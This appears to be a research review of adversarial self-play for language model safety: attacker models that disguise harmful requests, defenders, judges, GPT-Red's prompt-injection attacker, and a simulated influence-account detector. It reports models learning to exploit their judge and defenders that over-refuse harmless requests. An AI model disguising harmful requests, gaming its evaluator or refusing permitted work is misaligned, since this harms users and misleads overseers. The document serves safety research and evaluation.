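In the Core War experiments, a language model with fixed weights wrote the competing programs, and the rules of the game determined the winner. AI safety researchers have built contests in which the language models themselves compete and training updates both players. One model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to draw out a harmful answer, and the other, the defender, learns to respond safely. A third model usually judges the answers.

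The usual alternative is to train the defender on a fixed set of attacks collected in advance. The defender may then overfit to those attacks, whereas an attacker that keeps learning can change its prompts once the defender learns to handle them.

### How the game differs from pursuit

A predator catches its prey when the two robots touch, which a simulator can detect without error. There is no such simple test for whether an answer is harmful. If the judge makes mistakes, either player can learn to exploit them.

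Unlike prey, which only have to escape, a defending language model must also keep helping people with ordinary requests, including ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a Linux computer. If the score ignores this, the highest-scoring defender may refuse too many requests to be useful.

Suppose a defender gets 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests. The first scoring rule gives it 1 point for a safe answer and −1 for a harmful one. The second rule adds another point for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and subtracts a point for answering a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The careful defender in the table refuses 45 of the harmful requests, gives harmful answers to the other five, and answers all the harmless ones.

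| Defender | Average score, safety only | Average score, safety and correct refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 |

The defender that refuses everything wins under the first rule but clearly loses under the second. However, the second rule ranks the careful defender higher only if enough of the requests are harmless. If all 100 requests were harmful and the careful defender refused 90 of them, it would average 1.6, while the defender that refuses everything would average 2.

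### One model in both roles

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one model to play both attacker and defender. Their method, Self-RedTeam, starts each game with a harmful or harmless request. As the attacker, the model rewrites harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look suspicious. It then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. The WildGuard classifier labels the prompt and the answer, and the score follows the second rule above. The attacker gets the opposite of the defender's score, plus a bonus if its rewrite stays as harmful or harmless as the original.

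Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of this kind of game, the defender answers every prompt safely. If one prompt drew a harmful answer, the attacker could send it every time, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. "Safe" here means whatever the judge accepts. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the defender is helpful, since a defender that refused everything would be safe too.

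The main baseline was a defender trained by reinforcement learning on fixed prompts. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. The first two columns show how often the model gave harmful answers to disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset and to DAN, a collection of jailbreaks found in public use. The last column shows how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

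| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 74.2% | 21.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed prompts | 51.4% | 12.2% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.0% | 21.0% |
| Fixed prompts and ordinary conversation | 50.5% | 10.4% | 35.5% |
| Self-play and ordinary conversation | 37.2% | 10.6% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much safer than training on fixed prompts did, but both methods made it worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding examples of ordinary conversation fixed this but made the model somewhat less safe, and on DAN, self-play was no longer safer than training on fixed prompts.

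The baseline also seems to have trained only on undisguised requests. Some of the benefit of self-play may therefore come from training on disguised requests rather than from the attacker's learning.

Liu and colleagues also used three independent attack methods that adjust their prompts to the model under attack. Against the 14B model, one method's success rate fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent and another's from 17.0 to 10.5 per cent. The third, which plans whole conversations, still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. This is good evidence that the defence also works against attackers it was not trained with. But none of these methods trained a new attacker's weights against the frozen defender, which was the test that exposed weaknesses in the Go programs.

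### Separate models with different goals

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) argues against sharing weights between attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is itself unsafe. Its method, AdvGame, trains two separate models.

The AdvGame paper also argues against making the attacker's payoff the exact opposite of the defender's, because an attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer. In AdvGame, the attacker instead gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. Gibberish is bad for both players, so the payoffs do not sum to zero.

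The judge picks the better of two answers, because language models tend to be more reliable at comparisons than at giving numerical scores. Copies of the two players generate the training prompts and answers, and each copy's weights are a moving average over recent updates.

On Qwen2.5-7B, two independent methods that write readable attacks succeeded against the original model 45 and 49 per cent of the time. Their success rates fell to 37 and 40 per cent against Self-RedTeam's defender, and to 7 and 10 per cent against AdvGame's. A third method, which can produce unreadable strings, succeeded slightly more often against AdvGame's defender (25 per cent) than against Self-RedTeam's (23 per cent). AdvGame's attacker had trained only on readable language, so its defender was strongest against the kind of attack it had trained against.

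Some of the safety came from refusing too much. AdvGame's Llama defender complied with only 69.9 per cent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 98.8 per cent for the original model.

Paulus and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. Each number below is the share of attacks that got a harmful answer from the Qwen defender. HarmBench is another set of attacks prepared in advance.

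| Version of AdvGame | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack better | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| No averaging over recent weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

A learning attacker helped, but less than the comparing judge or the averaged copies. Paulus and colleagues suggest that without averaging, the models overfit to recent changes. Averaging also makes each player's opponent change more slowly, which may matter for the same reason as the slow turnover in Simione and Nolfi's populations.

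### When the judge is wrong

The version with separate scores seemed to do better during training because both players earned higher rewards on validation prompts, but it did worse on the outside tests. The models had learned to exploit the new judge, and the rewards could not show this because that same judge assigned them.

Differences between judges also make studies hard to compare. The unmodified Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 86 per cent of the disguised WildJailbreak requests according to Liu and colleagues, but to 70 per cent according to Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 86 per cent for the original model and 32 per cent for a defender trained with its own method, AdvGRPO. It compares these results with AdvGame's 8.5 per cent, a figure copied from the earlier paper, so part of the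 gap between the two defenders may come from the judges.

Even the share of successful attacks can mislead, because an attack can count as a success while producing an answer of little use. In *CHASE* (2026), an attacker and a defender trained against each other for three rounds. The attacker's success rate rose from 51 to 62 and then 76 per cent, but the harmful answers it obtained became much less convincing, falling from 4.79 to 2.38 on a five-point scale. The defender's average harm score against five attacks kept out of training also fell, from 0.272 to 0.115.

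The problem remains when a programmed rule replaces the judge. In one game at OpenAI, the defender was told not to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the program that checked the rule counted the Chinese characters as a violation.

One safeguard is to evaluate with a judge that wasn't used in training. Liu and colleagues trained a defender with a classifier other than WildGuard and found that it still improved when scored by WildGuard. The gains are therefore unlikely to have come from fooling one particular judge, though the two classifiers may make some of the same mistakes. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge along with the players, on labels chosen by majority vote among several experts. The judge can then learn from new kinds of prompts and answers, but scores from different stages of training are harder to compare because the judge's standard has changed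 too.

### Attackers that settle on one trick

The contest can also become one-sided. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the defender dominated if both models started without preparation, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. They avoided this disengagement by first training the attacker alone. In three runs without this preparation, the average share of harmful answers on WildJailbreak was 32 per cent, compared with 22 per cent with it, but the results varied so much between runs that the size of the benefit is uncertain.

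A defender may learn little from an attacker that keeps using the same approach, even if the attacks succeed. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86 per cent of its attacks used one tactic. In self-play, no tactic made up more than 30 per cent of attacks.

Other studies found that a learning defender was not enough to keep attacks varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, which they think may explain why their defender did poorly on DAN. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), 83 to 88 per cent of late attacks began with a common opening when the defender was learning, compared with 80 to 92 per cent when it was frozen. But each defender update was short, so more defender training might have made a difference.

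*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system at OpenAI that trains one attacker against many defenders. The attacker specialises in prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page, email or file mislead a model that reads them. Early versions with a single defender often produced attackers that used a narrow range of methods. With several defenders, each robust to different attacks, the attacker learned to look for the weaknesses of the one it faced. In a test with nine frozen defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others.

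OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its latest model at the time. In scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in less than 4 per cent of attempts, and none of the human-written attacks from that competition worked. On harder tests, which used GPT-Red's strongest attacks or kinds of task not included in training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 per cent and 89 per cent of attacks.

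The human attacks came from outside the training process, but the people who wrote them had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adapt its prompts, but its attacks had helped train the defender. A new attacker trained against the frozen GPT-5.6 would be a harder test and might succeed more often.

### Checking for cycles and forgotten attacks

A defender can become safer overall and still lose its resistance to an old attack. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (O'Reilly et al., 2020) lists this forgetting as a separate problem from cycling, because a population may lose an ability without returning to an earlier strategy.

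In their main results, Liu, Paulus, Bullwinkel and their colleagues compare finished defenders. These comparisons can show that a defender improved on the original model, but not whether an earlier version handled some attacks better. A master tournament between saved defenders and saved attackers would help answer that.

Wallace and colleagues tested successive versions of the attacker against every saved defender. Later versions almost always did better than earlier ones, even against the early defenders. This is good evidence that the attacker made historical progress rather than cycling, at least within that run. An attacker trained against a fixed defender did well mainly against that defender.

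Two other systems store past opponents. *DACE* (2026) defines a measure of forgetting and mixes new attacks with old ones that still threaten the defender. It records how often each stored attack succeeds and removes those that are no longer useful. *CoER* (2026) compares storing past opponents for one player with storing them for both. Storing them for both raised the share of tasks completed safely by 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points, but without repeated training runs, such a small difference could be due to chance.

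### Simulated influence accounts and a detector

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) applies similar training to influence campaigns on social media. The simulated accounts learn from records of campaigns that Twitter linked to governments. A trained policy chooses the type, emotion and timing of each post, and a fixed language model writes the text. The detector reads an account's posts in order. After each post, it can wait, flag the account or pass it as ordinary.

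The detector gets 1 point for a correct decision, loses 1 for flagging an ordinary account, and loses 2 for passing a campaign account. It also loses a small amount for waiting. If p is the probability that an account belongs to a campaign, flagging it now earns 2p − 1 on average and passing it earns 1 − 3p, so flagging is better when p is above 0.4. With equal penalties, the threshold would be 0.5, so the larger penalty for passing a campaign account favors more false alarms and fewer missed campaigns.

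Training alternates between the account policy and the detector, freezing one while updating the other. Both sides sometimes train on stored material from earlier in the run. Tian and Rizoiu ran ten such games with different starting policies and goals, including one in which the accounts did not learn.

They represented each player by an equal mixture of its last several snapshots, drawing one at random for each simulated account history. The result then depends less on which strategy was ahead when training stopped. If the players' strategies cycle, the mixture covers several phases of a short cycle, but only part of a cycle longer than the window of snapshots. Training could stop once average scores were stable over two consecutive windows, but a regular cycle could also meet this condition.

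Finally, Tian and Rizoiu tested the accounts from every game against the detectors from every game. They also trained a new detector on all ten kinds of account, from easiest to hardest to detect. This detector faced varied opponents that did not adapt to it.

They tested it on real Twitter data, including eight campaigns left out of training. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed campaign accounts and false alarms. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

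| Detector | Campaigns used in training, new accounts | Later campaigns by known actors | Campaigns by new actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on archived campaigns only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Trained in a single game | 0.85–0.88 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Trained on all ten, random order | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Trained on all ten, easiest first | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| IOHunter, an existing detector | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

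Coevolution with one kind of opponent helped only slightly against new actors and made the detector worse on the other two tests. Most of the improvement came from combining opponents from different games and ordering them by difficulty. The final detector's lead over IOHunter, which also uses links between accounts, is smaller than the variation between runs.

Tian and Rizoiu also trained new simulated accounts against each frozen detector for 100 rounds. The final detector missed 18 to 23 per cent of them, while the one trained only on archived campaigns missed 52 to 81 per cent. A detector from a single game clearly overfitted to its opponents. It missed 31 per cent of new accounts that started from the same policy as those opponents, but 64 per cent of those that started from another. The test is limited because the new accounts started from the same three policies as the training opponents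 and had little time to learn.

The real-data tests also contained equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts, but campaign accounts are probably rare on a real platform. If one account in 100 belonged to a campaign, a detector that caught 85 per cent of campaign accounts and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of ordinary ones would flag about 12 ordinary accounts for every campaign account it caught.
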